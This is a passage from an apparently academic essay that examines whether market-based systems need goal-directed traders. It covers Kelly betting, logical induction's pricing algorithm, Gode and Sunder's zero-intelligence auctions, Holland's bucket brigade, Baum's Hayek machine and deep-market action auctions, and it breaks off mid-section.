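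Seeking the highest expected profit can ruin a trader. Suppose a trader correctly gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the price stays at 0.50. Betting everything on Yes each round gives the highest expected profit, because wealth doubles on a win and so grows by an average of 20 per cent a round. But a single No leaves the trader with nothing, and the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. A trader that follows the Kelly rule stakes a fifth of its wealth each round and never loses it all. Selection by wealth will therefore nearly always remove the trader that seeks the most expected profit and keep one that merely follows the formula.

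Alchian had a related worry about firms. Under uncertainty, each action a firm could take has a range of possible results, and these ranges overlap. An action with a higher average profit may also carry a greater risk of loss, so a firm cannot choose between actions just by aiming to maximise profit. However, an actual profit is easy to recognise once the firm has made it.

Alchian illustrated a weakness of this filter with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If enough players start, long survival may be due only to luck, and so may a trader's wealth.

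Alchian called his model without motivation extreme, and did not claim that real firms lack purposes. He went on to add people who copy successful firms and try things out. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article's origins, evolutionary economists welcome Alchian's article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as saying that firms cannot operate as rational profit maximisers, but that economists can still make useful predictions because markets "adopt" the firms that suit their environments.

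Both lessons are compatible with the filter. If selection leaves behind the firms that a profit seeker would have built, then treating the survivors as profit seekers will often predict their behavior well, but that doesn't show that they seek profit. An internal market is a clearer case than an economy because a programmer can build traders that have no motives, whereas Alchian had to pretend that business people had none.

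### How logical induction sets its prices

The three constant forecasters are very simple, and an objector may suspect that a market would need cleverer traders with aims of their own to reason about anything difficult. The best test case is logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of a reasoner that prices mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

A trader in this theory is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. A strategy is a formula that takes the prices through that day and returns the number of shares to buy or sell. The formula can use ordinary arithmetic and take the larger of two numbers. A trader is efficient if some program can write its strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

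Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, which must have the same truth value. The trader buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in an amount equal to the difference in price. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.45, it buys 0.05 of a share at 0.40 and sells the same amount at 0.45. The two holdings cancel out whether the statement is true or false, and the trader keeps a profit of 0.0025. It needs no opinion about the statement, and the same formula would work even if nobody knew what the statement meant. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a main difference from older methods of combining expert advice, in which each expert has to predict the world.

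They often write as if traders were people. They call a trader "clever", or say it has "skepticism" about a price, which leads the reader to picture someone thinking before placing orders. Kenny objected to this kind of talk, but the theorist's reply to him is easy to carry out here because the definition contains only the formulas. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) design markets that choose actions, and they similarly stipulate that their traders are "not utility-maximizers but programs".

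The construction has to produce prices that no efficient trader can exploit. To exploit prices is to make unlimited profits from them at a limited risk. If "1 + 1 = 2" always cost 50 cents, a trader could exploit that price by buying one share every day. It would have nothing to show for the money it paid until a proof appeared, but from then on it would gain 50 cents a day forever. Whether a trader counts as exploiting the prices depends only on its holdings, valued in every way that the theorems proved so far still allow, and not on whether it was trying to make money.

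The algorithm that finds such prices first lists the traders by going through every pair of a program and a time limit. Each day it runs a listed program for the allowed number of steps. If the program returns a valid strategy in that time, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise that trader does nothing that day. The list includes every efficient trader at least once, along with many useless ones. The first trader becomes active on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on, so the algorithm handles only finitely many traders at a time.

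The algorithm includes versions of each trader with different budgets. One may lose at most $1, another at most $2, and so on. The algorithm scales down a version's orders whenever they could take its losses past its budget. Earlier gains leave more room for new orders, and a version that has used up its budget stops trading, so selection by wealth operates here too. The algorithm then adds all the versions together into one trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. The version of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets a weight of 1 / 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. For example, the first trader's $1 version has a weight of 1/4, and the third trader's $2 version has a weight of 1/32. With these weights, the versions' weighted losses can never add up to more than $2.

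The last step each day is to set prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. These prices must suit the firm's orders, which themselves depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues make this possible by allowing only continuous strategies, in which a small change in price makes only a small change in the order. Prices can then be adjusted by a continuous rule that raises a price when the firm would buy at that price and lowers it when the firm would sell, while keeping it in the range from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit.

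For example, suppose the firm's strategy for some statement is to buy 0.6 − *p* shares at price *p*, where a negative number means selling. At 0.50 it would buy a tenth of a share and gain 5 cents if the statement were true. At 0.60 it would neither buy nor sell, so 0.60 is the stable price.

If a trader's orders change abruptly with price, there may be no stable price. Consider the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents" and a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at any other price. The trader profits at every price, because the statement is true when its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. Requiring orders to vary continuously with price rules this trader out, since any trader that switches from buying to selling must then reduce its orders smoothly to zero at some price in between.

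The theorem proves that stable prices exist but does not identify them. The algorithm finds prices close enough to them by trying one list of fractions after another. For each list, it calculates what the firm would gain under every combination of true and false for the statements the firm trades in. On day *n*, it accepts the first list for which that gain is never more than 1/2ⁿ dollars. On day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, so in the example the algorithm would reject 0.50 and accept 0.60.

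The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to $1, so the firm can never gain more than $1 in total. Suppose some efficient trader could exploit the market. That trader is on the list, and because its losses are limited, one of its budgeted versions could exploit the market too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

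### Where the search takes place

This algorithm clearly involves search. The part that sets the prices generates candidates, tests each one against a standard and stops at the first that passes, which meets the working definition of search. The list of traders adds a looser kind of search. It generates every efficient program without judging any of them, and the results of their bets then determine which ones keep their influence. No part of the algorithm goes through the list to pick the best trader. Alchian said much the same of an economy, where the system discovers success through scattered attempts and not through any individual's search.

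The price setter is the obvious candidate for a hidden executive. It is powerful, but its task is narrow. It receives the firm's strategy and the past prices, but not the theorems, which the algorithm uses to work out the budgets. So a high price on a statement cannot come from the price setter judging the statement to be true. The price setter does arithmetic on one list of fractions, compares the result with a number and moves on to the next list. An explanation that breaks an agent into simpler and simpler parts can easily end with this kind of search.

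Still, Garrabrant and colleagues built this search in themselves, so the trading does not explain it. They included it because strategies that respond to prices in complicated ways leave no simple formula for the price. The Kelly market has such a formula and learns without any search. Logical induction would therefore give little help to a market theorist who wants to show how search arises from parts that do not search, even though its traders need not search for profitable trades.

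Some of the listed traders do search, since the list includes every efficient program, even those that plan, but the proof does not rely on this. A trader is just its sequence of strategies, so a planner and a lookup table that produced the same strategies would be the same trader. The explanation of why the prices are good therefore does not depend on the traders having aims, which in Hale's terms makes it non-transmissive with respect to those aims.

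The explanation is partly transmissive with respect to the traders' abilities, because market prices come to reflect a pattern when some trader on the list responds to it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market built from less capable programs, such as those that run in time proportional to *n*, would lack some of the good properties. The market does add something by combining the traders. Each trader can track one simple relation, like the link between a statement and its double negation, while the prices reflect a huge number of these relations together. The market therefore replaces a capable reasoner with less capable parts, but individual traders still have to detect each pattern.

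Logical induction is also purely theoretical. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use and call its running time abysmal. They also prove that no computable formula can predict how long the prices of provable statements will take to come close to $1. Logical induction shows that sophisticated belief does not require traders with aims, but it gives no evidence that any brain or working machine is organised this way.

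### Forecasts without pursuit

So premise 2 is false for these markets. But they only make forecasts, so they do not explain how a system chooses actions to bring about particular outcomes. A market that prices a flood at 0.95 is equally accurate whether or not the flood is welcome.

Such a market arguably does pursue accurate prices. If someone moved nearly all the money in the Kelly market to its worst forecaster, later settlements would move it back, and the price would recover. This fits the working definition of goal-directedness weakly, as a thermostat does, with the match between price and frequency as the outcome. It also arises from traders that have no goals, which is a modest point in favor of a theory of this kind.

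The market only adjusts its prices to fit the world. An agent that wants a dry house has to change the world to fit its goal, for example by closing a window. Neither the Kelly rule nor logical induction includes a way to do this, and better forecasts would not provide one. If a designer connects the market to behaviour, the theorist still has to show that the connection did not introduce a goal.

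## Experiments with traders that bid at random

Markets determine who gets which goods as well as producing forecasts, and economists have measured how much of that allocation depends on what the traders want. In the best-known test, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that name prices at random. These programs make no forecasts, have no memory, and never compare one bid with another. If a market full of them works well, the market rather than the traders seems to be responsible. Critics replied that the programs followed one rule that makes sense only for a trader with something to gain.

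### The double auction and its efficiency

Gode and Sunder used a double auction, the format of most financial exchanges. Buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and only the highest bid and the lowest ask count. When a bid meets or exceeds an ask, the buyer and seller trade at the price of whichever offer was posted first.

In these experiments, the experimenter gives each buyer private valuations and each seller private costs. A buyer's valuation is the most she can pay for a unit without losing money, because the experimenter will redeem the unit for that amount. A seller's cost is the least he can accept without a loss. The gain from a trade is the buyer's valuation minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how they split it.

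Allocative efficiency is the total gain that traders achieve, divided by the largest total they could have achieved. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five units on each side. The buyers' valuations are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the sellers' costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Pairing 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5 gives gains of 9, 5 and 1. Their total, 15, is the maximum, and reaching it requires that the other four traders do not trade. But if 10 trades with 9, 8 with 7 and so on, each of the five trades gains only 1, for a total of 5. Efficiency is then 33 per cent, even though no trader has lost money.

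Textbook theory predicts a price between 5 and 6 in this market, because at that price three buyers would want to buy and three sellers would want to sell. Economists call this the equilibrium price.

### From students to one line of code

Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, tells how the experiment came about. The press had blamed automated trading for the 1987 stock market crash. Sunder doubted this and designed a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. In a classroom market in 1989, six buyers and six sellers, mostly MBA students, traded at keyboards without knowing each other's numbers. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

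The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with how the students traded by hand, but their prices also settled between $82 and $86 after starting near $100. The students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, so Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line. A seller's copy asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and a buyer's copy bid a random amount between zero and its valuation, with every amount in the range equally likely.

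Twelve copies of this program, six on each side, produced more erratic prices than the students had, but the prices still moved towards the equilibrium. Efficiency was about 99 per cent, almost the same as in the human market. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a programming mistake and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

The published study covers five markets with different valuations and costs. Human traders, constrained programs and unconstrained programs each traded in all five. The constrained programs could not bid above their valuations or sell below their costs, while the unconstrained ones could name any price in the permitted range. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), a survey of the field, reprints the average efficiencies, in per cent:

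| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained random programs | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Constrained random programs | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Human traders | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained programs' efficiency was within about a percentage point of the human traders' in four markets and nearly seven points higher in the fifth. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

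### How random bids sort the traders

A constrained program's bids carry information about its valuation. In Tubaro's example, a buyer with a valuation of 10 bids at random between 0 and 10, and one with a valuation of 4 bids at random between 0 and 4. The first outbids the second 80 per cent of the time. Because the auction gives priority to the highest bid, the buyers who should trade tend to trade first.

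Without the constraint, both buyers draw from the same range and each outbids the other half the time, so the auction doesn't favor the buyer with the higher valuation. If trading continued until all five units were sold, the total gain would be 5 however the traders paired up, because the valuations add up to 30 and the costs to 25. The efficiency of unconstrained programs therefore depends heavily on how much the wrong trades reduce the total gain, which probably explains why it varies so much between markets.

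The rules of the auction also affect efficiency. In a simple model that Sunder describes, one seller has an item that costs him nothing, one buyer values it at 1, and a huge crowd of other buyers each value it at a smaller amount β. If the item goes to a buyer at random, one of the crowd almost always gets it, and efficiency can fall to nearly zero when β is small.

If everyone submits one random bid and the highest bidder gets the item, somebody in so large a crowd will bid almost exactly β. The first buyer's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below β with probability β. The item then goes to someone who values it less, at a loss of 1 − β. The expected loss is therefore β(1 − β). This is small when β is low, because the crowd rarely wins, and when β is high, because the crowd values the item almost as much as the first buyer does. It is never more than a quarter,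 so expected efficiency is at least 75 per cent.

If the seller can also name a random asking price, as in a double auction, the worst case improves to 81 per cent, because the crowd's bid must now beat both the first buyer's bid and the seller's ask before the item goes to the wrong person. That figure assumes several rounds of bidding. With only one round, the minimum is 50 per cent, because a random bid is often lower than a random ask and no trade takes place.

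So the same random bidding gives very different results under different rules, which supports Gode and Sunder. But all of these results also rely on bids that stay below the bidder's valuation.

### The dispute over the no-loss limit

Gode and Sunder described that limit as a budget constraint and saw it as a form of market discipline, because an exchange cannot let people make deals they won't be able to pay for. On this view, the limit belongs to the market and not to the traders.

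Gjerstad and Shachat reject this interpretation in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, which they circulated in 2007 and later revised. An exchange has good reason to stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but no reason to stop a buyer with $100 from bidding $60 for something worth only $50 to her. It also wouldn't know her valuation. To enforce the limit, the exchange would have to ask buyers for their valuations, which they could lie about, then search them for extra cash and confiscate it.

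*Exploring Narrative Economics* (2020) describes a version by John Duffy and Utku Ünver that uses a budget constraint in the ordinary sense. A buyer's cash balance is the only cap on its bid, so it can pay more than a unit is worth to it.

Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that Gode and Sunder had imposed individual rationality. Following Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), they call a trader individually rational if it attempts only trades that leave it at least as well off as before. They add that Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had already proved in 1975 that, under weak conditions, random proposals of this kind lead to an allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. They argue that the traders' behaviour must be crucial after all, because the unconstrained programs did badly.

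The criticism of Gode and Sunder is close to the homunculus objection. They tried to explain an orderly result without purposeful traders, but their critics found some purposeful behaviour in each trader.

Tubaro takes a position in between. She agrees that the limit is not a budget constraint, because a valuation depends on what a buyer prefers as well as on what she owns. But avoiding bad trades requires much less of a trader than looking for the best one. In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit described buyers like this, who never pay more for a thing than it is worth to them but do not try to maximise their gain. In Tubaro's terms, the random programs make trades that improve their utility without maximising it.

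Sunder has since conceded part of the point. He now calls the no-loss condition a weak form of individual rationality, but says it is so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from a budget or settlement constraint. Gjerstad and Shachat's example of the buyer with $100 makes it hard to accept that the two are so similar.

However, Gjerstad and Shachat go too far in the other direction when they say individual rationality is sufficient for an efficient allocation. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops Gode and Sunder's assumption that traders draw new prices after every deal. Individual rationality then no longer guarantees efficiency in a double auction, and the double auction does better than other formats in which traders deal one after another. Efficiency seems to need both individual rationality and the auction's rules.

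### Prices that miss the equilibrium

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices converge to the equilibrium, but this claim has held up less well. In their markets, prices tend to approach it during a trading day. Buyers with high valuations and sellers with low costs usually make their deals early and leave, so the range of possible prices narrows. But the next day everyone returns with new units, and prices scatter again. The programs do not improve from one day to the next.

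Gjerstad and Shachat compared how much prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for constrained random programs and 1.70 for human traders. It was 1.74 for a program that estimates from past offers how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. So in this comparison, the human-like price variation came from traders that search for the most profitable price.

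An experiment by Brewer and colleagues (2002), which Tubaro discusses, supports the explanation based on departing traders. They replaced the units that traders had traded, so supply and demand stayed the same all day. Prices among the random programs then showed no tendency towards equilibrium.

According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that the average price among random traders comes close to the equilibrium only if the supply and demand curves are about equally steep. Suppose, for example, that plenty of sellers all have a cost of $50, while buyers' valuations range from $100 down to $10. The equilibrium price is $50. No constrained seller will accept less, so every error is upwards and the average price must be too high. When the curves mirror each other, errors in the two directions tend to cancel.

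Cliff and Bruten therefore designed traders that adjust their profit margins. Each trader raises its margin when the market accepts offers less competitive than its own, and lowers it when it is losing deals. In some cases, this cut the gap between traders' actual profits and the profits that theory predicts to about a tenth of the gap with random traders. Like the trader that lowers its bid after a loss, these traders are goal-directed but do not search.

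For an agent built from a market, prices may matter more than efficiency. If the price is meant to be the agent's belief, a market whose price swings widely would forecast poorly even if it allocated goods well.

### Goal, rule or outside limit

As with the Kelly bettors, changing the payoffs can show whether "never trade at a loss" is a goal of the random programs. Suppose a buyer's valuation is $100 and the exchange starts charging buyers $10 per purchase. A trader that aimed to avoid losses would stop bidding above $90. The random program would still bid up to $100, and if it bought at $95 it would lose $5. So the limit is a rule rather than a goal, and the program is a fixed-rule trader whose rule includes a random draw.

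Individual rationality in Luce and Raiffa's sense does not show that the traders want anything. A vending machine that refuses to sell a drink for less than its owner paid for it also never trades at a loss, and nobody would say that the machine wants anything. Gjerstad and Shachat are right that the limit describes the traders' behaviour and not the exchange's rules. They also conclude from it that the market needs a profit motive, but that does not follow, because the programs make only trades that pay even though nothing in them responds to whether a trade pays.

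The ban on bidding above the valuation could be built into the trader or imposed from outside. Sunder's line of code never draws a number above the valuation, whereas Tubaro describes software outside the traders that blocked such bids. A program that generated bids and a second component that rejected those failing a check would together be doing a very simple kind of search. The accepted bids would have the same distribution in both cases, though rejected bids would use up turns. Efficiency would probably be much the same, so where the limit is enforced matters little for Gode and Sunder's result.

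What the enforcer has to know matters more for the homunculus objection. On a real exchange it would need to know what every buyer wants, while in an internal market it only has to make a comparison with a stored number. Explaining where that number comes from is harder.

Gode and Sunder set the traders' valuations themselves. That is harmless in a market for one good, but Tubaro points out that valuations cannot stay fixed in a market for several goods. In an example from Alfred Marshall, a failed coffee harvest raises what people will pay for tea. Something then has to update the valuations, and a random draw cannot. If a capable part is hidden in these experiments, it is more likely to be the source of the valuations than the rule against losses.

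### When the traders' ability matters

Gode and Sunder compared random programs with people, whereas Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, increased the traders' ability step by step. The traders were large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and they traded in a prediction market. Three traders took turns trading a single contract. Each had private information, and their combined information determined whether the contract would pay out. Galanis formed twelve teams from eight models, which scored from 7 to 46 on a published index of ability, and the teams traded in 1,772 markets.

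There were four puzzles. On the two easiest, the median market gave the correct outcome a probability close to 1. On the third it gave 0.73, and on the hardest it gave 0.50, which is no better than chance.

More capable teams made smaller errors on average, mainly because fewer of their markets ended with a price that strongly favored the wrong answer. Ability had no statistically significant effect on the median market's error. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. These models did better than the earlier ones on the three easier puzzles. They failed about as often on the hardest puzzle, but their prices tended to finish near 0.50 instead of near the wrong extreme.

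The third puzzle shows why a fixed rule would struggle here. The contract pays only if three facts are all true, and each trader knows whether one of them is. When all three are true, each trader starts with a probability of 0.25. If the traders were Kelly bettors that never changed their forecasts, the price would stay at 0.25, the average of their three equal forecasts. For the price to reach 1, the traders have to work out from price movements what the others know. Gode and Sunder's programs didn't need this ability because each buyer's bid depended only on its own valuation.

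Galanis's results do not contradict those from the experiments with random bidders. His market set prices by an automatic formula instead of a double auction, and its purpose was to combine information rather than allocate goods. He told some traders to maximise their payoff in the current round and others to maximise it over all their rounds, which made no significant difference to accuracy. Both groups had a payoff to pursue, so the experiment did not test traders without an aim.

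### Efficient trade without an agent

A market of random bidders falls well short of an agent, even at 99 per cent efficiency. The experimenters calculate the total gain from valuations they chose, and no trader or part of the auction tracks it. Profit does not select among the traders either, because the random programs return each day with new units and none loses influence by bidding badly.

An allocation is also finished once the buyers have the goods. If the programs traded electric heaters, the heaters would tend to go to the buyers with the highest valuations. If the heaters then made the building too hot, the programs would keep bidding as before until someone changed the valuations.

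## Auctions for the right to act

Gode and Sunder's random bidders would keep buying heaters for an overheated building because no trader's profit would depend on the temperature. In an action auction, the trader that wins the right to act does make a profit or a loss depending on what happens afterwards.

Rewards often arrive several actions late, which makes it hard to pay the right traders. If one trader unlocks a door and another picks up the food behind it, the food appears only after the second action, although the first was just as necessary. Designers of action auctions deal with this by making each trader buy the current situation from the trader that produced it.

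### Holland's bucket brigade

In the 1980s, John Holland designed learning systems made of simple rules that he called classifiers. Each has a condition and an action, such as "if there is a locked door ahead, use the key". *Method of controlling a classifier system*, a patent for one such system, explains that the system cannot use everything its classifiers produce, so each classifier must bid for its results to be used. A number called strength serves as the classifier's money, and the system periodically replaces weak classifiers with new ones.

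The bucket brigade is the rule that moves strength from one classifier to another. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade*, Holland (1985) described how classifiers that act at one step receive payments from those that act at the next. When the environment, which Holland called the "ultimate consumer", pays a reward, the classifiers active at that moment share it equally. A classifier early in a sequence may never receive the reward directly, but it profits if the classifiers that pay it profit.

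Suppose a classifier always bids a tenth of its strength and earns a reward of 10 whenever it acts. With a strength of 50, it pays 5 and receives 10, so its strength rises to 55 and its next bid to 5.5. Its strength stops growing at 100, when it pays 10 and receives 10. The classifier that acts just before it now receives 10 each time, so that classifier's strength climbs towards 100 too. After enough repetitions, even the first classifier in a long sequence bids about as much as the final reward.

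Each classifier bids a constant fraction of its strength. While its income exceeds its bid, its strength grows, and its bid rises with it until bid and income are equal. The classifier follows this fixed rule without estimating anything, so premise 2 of the homunculus argument, that traders pick their trades for the profit they bring, is false of these classifiers.

Holland's systems did not work very well, however. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) report in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that the systems rarely managed stable sequences of more than a few classifiers. They attribute this to sharing the reward, which lets a classifier profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its own action does harm.

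### The Hayek machine

In Eric Baum's alternative, one trader at a time buys the whole world. He named his system after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. The title of his first paper on it, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), could also summarize the discharge defence.

In the version Baum and Durdanovic tested, each trader is a short computer program. Before an auction, every trader runs on a simulated copy of the world and returns a number for the state it would reach. It bids that number or all its wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions in the real world. It then collects any reward, along with the winning bid in the next auction.

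Traders that become rich enough create mutated copies of themselves, give the copies starting money and take a share of their profits. Every trader also pays a tiny tax on the computing steps it uses. The system removes a trader when its wealth falls below its starting money.

The main experiment used Blocks World, a standard test for planning programs. There are four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a template that the machine cannot touch, and the other three hold a matching set of blocks in a random arrangement. The machine can move the top block of any of these three stacks to another. It has to copy the template onto the second stack and then signal that it has finished. A correct copy of a template *n* blocks high earns a reward of *n*. Partial progress earns nothing, although a tall stack can take thousands of moves.

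The first traders were random programs. Baum and Durdanovic began with one-block problems and introduced taller stacks as the machine improved. In one set of runs, the programs could use a function called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy match the template. After a few hundred thousand practice problems, the machine solved 100-block problems almost every time. The best run solved nearly 90 per cent of 200-block problems with three colours.

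Baum and Durdanovic also tried other learning methods on an easier version of the puzzle, in which the program did not have to announce that it had finished. A neural network trained to judge positions solved problems of up to about eight blocks with the help of NumCorrect. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination, reliably solved only problems of four or five blocks.

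### How the block-stacking market works

The successful populations contained a thousand or more traders. Each trader's bid was roughly a constant times NumCorrect, plus another constant. Baum and Durdanovic found three types:

- "Cleaners" take blocks off the copy.
- "Stackers", by far the most common, move blocks around and add several to the copy.
- "Closers" announce that the copy is finished.

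At the start, the copy usually has a wrong block near the bottom, so NumCorrect is low whatever a trader does. A cleaner then wins because its second constant is positive. Once the wrong blocks are gone, the stacker whose simulated moves produce the most correct blocks bids highest. When no stacker can add anything, a closer wins.

This market is goal-directed under the working definition. If someone put a wrong block on the copy halfway through, a cleaner should win the next auction and remove it. But each trader only applies a formula to the position that its own program would produce. It does not subtract the price from the value, and repeated losses would not change its formula, though running short of money would limit its bids. Premise 2 is therefore false of the Hayek machine too, and this time the whole system acts on the world.

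The market also searches, even though its traders need not. Each trader proposes one set of actions and gives it one number, and the auction picks the set with the largest number. The auction does not need to understand blocks, so it is not the kind of hidden executive that Newell complained about. Generating, valuing and comparing the options are separate jobs that together make up the search. This division is the kind of explanation needed to answer the search version of the objection.

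But Baum and Durdanovic supplied two important parts themselves. One is the simulator, which shows each trader exactly what its actions would do. Predicting the consequences of actions is a large part of planning, and the market doesn't explain how a system could learn to do it. The other is NumCorrect, which measures progress towards the designers' goal.

When the machine was not given NumCorrect, its traders evolved an approximate version and solved problems of about 50 blocks. With an extra instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, the machine consistently discovered the exact function, but it ran far more slowly and after a week of computing could consistently solve only 20-block problems. A measure of progress can thus emerge from selection by wealth, although every run included the simulator.

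The control experiments are better evidence than the comparison with other methods that the market rules matter, because they changed one part of the same system at a time. When Baum and Durdanovic picked the winner at random, with better odds for higher bids, the machine never solved a problem of more than six blocks. When programming errors or rule changes let traders create money, the surviving traders exploited the loophole and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. So the payoff rule determined what kind of behaviour survived, whether or not the designers wanted it.

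### Motivation in the Hayek machine

Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, wrote that the algorithm gives each agent "the motivation of improving performance of the whole system". A program that returns a constant times NumCorrect has no such motive, and the machine would work the same way without the word "motivation". Taken literally, the word would make every trader a homunculus that wants the whole system to do well.

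Baum and Durdanovic first suppose that traders are rational, meaning that they make only profitable deals. If every piece of the world also has an owner and no payment creates or destroys money, a new trader can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the whole system. Baum and Durdanovic then admit that the first traders are far from rational, and say they hoped that irrational ones would go broke. Profit would then filter the traders, as it does Alchian's firms.

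The filter does not remove every trader that sometimes overbids. Baum and Durdanovic also tested the machine on Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle, and one solution took five auctions. The winning bids rose as the solution came closer, from about 6.7 to 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9. The reward was 13, so the last trader lost money, but it survived because it made a profit on other puzzles.

### The deep market

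Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a general version of these auctions, which they call a deep market. Each step goes as follows:

1. Every trader receives an observation of the current state and returns an action and a bid. If the bid is more than the trader's wealth, the algorithm lowers it to that amount.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the previous owner of the state.
3. The winner's action changes the state, and the winner collects any reward from the environment.
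4. The winner now owns the new state and will receive the next winning bid.

New traders join one at a time with some starting money, and a small rent can stop an owner from holding a state forever. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also suggest replacing the reward with "consumers" who bid for the states they like, which would bring in participants with their own values.

A small example shows how these rules can produce a goal. At the start of each episode, trader A always bids 5, wins and moves the system to a second state. There, trader B bids 8 and would end the episode at outcome X, while trader C bids 9 and would end it at outcome Y. A pays its 5 to the environment because nobody owns the starting state.

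Suppose only X pays a reward, which is 10. A and B each start with 10 units of money, and C starts with 20.

| | A's wealth | B's wealth | C's wealth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 20 | |
| After episode 1 | 14 | 10 | 11 | Y |
| After episode 2 | 18 | 10 | 2 | Y |
| After episode 3 | 21 | 12 | 2 | X |
| After episode 4 | 24 | 14 | 2 | X |

C wins the first two auctions in the second state, pays A 9 units each time and earns nothing. Its wealth drops from 20 to 11 and then to 2, so in the third episode it can bid only 2. B takes over, and from then on A gains 3 units an episode and B gains 2. While C was winning, A gained 4 an episode, so C was temporarily using its starting money to pay A for helping to reach the wrong outcome.

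If Y alone had paid 10 from the start, C would have paid 9 and received 10 in each episode, gaining 1 unit each time and keeping control. The traders, their bids and their starting money would have been the same. A's rule doesn't include X or Y, and B and C would each go to their own outcome whatever it paid. The reward therefore determines which outcome the system comes to pursue. Changing the reward midway is a harder case, because one of the traders may have run out of money by then.

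However, the traders cannot turn every reward into a goal. If reaching a third outcome, Z, paid 10 but neither B nor C led there, the market would never reach it. The payoff rule only selects among actions the traders already offer, just as the Kelly market could only promote forecasts its traders already made.

### Incentives for programs that ignore them

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe their traders as programs, not utility maximisers, but they also claim that at equilibrium each trader is "incentivized to bid the value function". The value function gives the total reward the system can expect from a state if it acts as well as possible from then on. They also claim that each trader is incentivised to choose the action with the highest expected reward.

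These two statements are in tension, because an incentive can change the behaviour only of something that responds to incentives. When X pays 10, the second state is worth 10, yet B always bids 8. B cannot raise its bid to win more auctions or lower it to save money, because its program contains only one bid.

The claim might mean that traders adjust their bids to make more money. Premise 2 would then be true, or nearly so, but the traders would no longer be the simple programs they were described as. A more charitable interpretation is that selection by wealth favours traders whose bids happen to be close to the value function.

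In the example, suppose a new trader, D, also leads to X but bids 9.50. It outbids B and gains 0.50 an episode, while A's profit rises to 4.50. Another newcomer bidding 9.90 could then displace D. A trader that bids more than 10 loses money each time and eventually runs out. The price therefore moves towards 10 even if no trader changes its bid. Rivals that copy A's move can push up the price of the starting state in the same way.

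This relies on a steady supply of suitable newcomers with enough money to compete, and rewards that stay the same long enough for selection to work. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave the conditions for convergence and optimality to future work, so the charitable interpretation is plausible but unproved. The A, B, C market reliably pursues X even though its prices never reach the value function, so a market can have a goal without being at this equilibrium.

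### Traders that learn to make a profit

There is a proof for a related design, but it concerns profit-seeking traders. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, set out to show when a society of self-interested agents behaves like a single agent that maximises reward. Each trader has one way of changing the state and a policy for deciding how much to bid. Its utility, if it wins, is the reward it collects plus the highest bid at the next step, minus the price it pays. (Later bids count for slightly less.)

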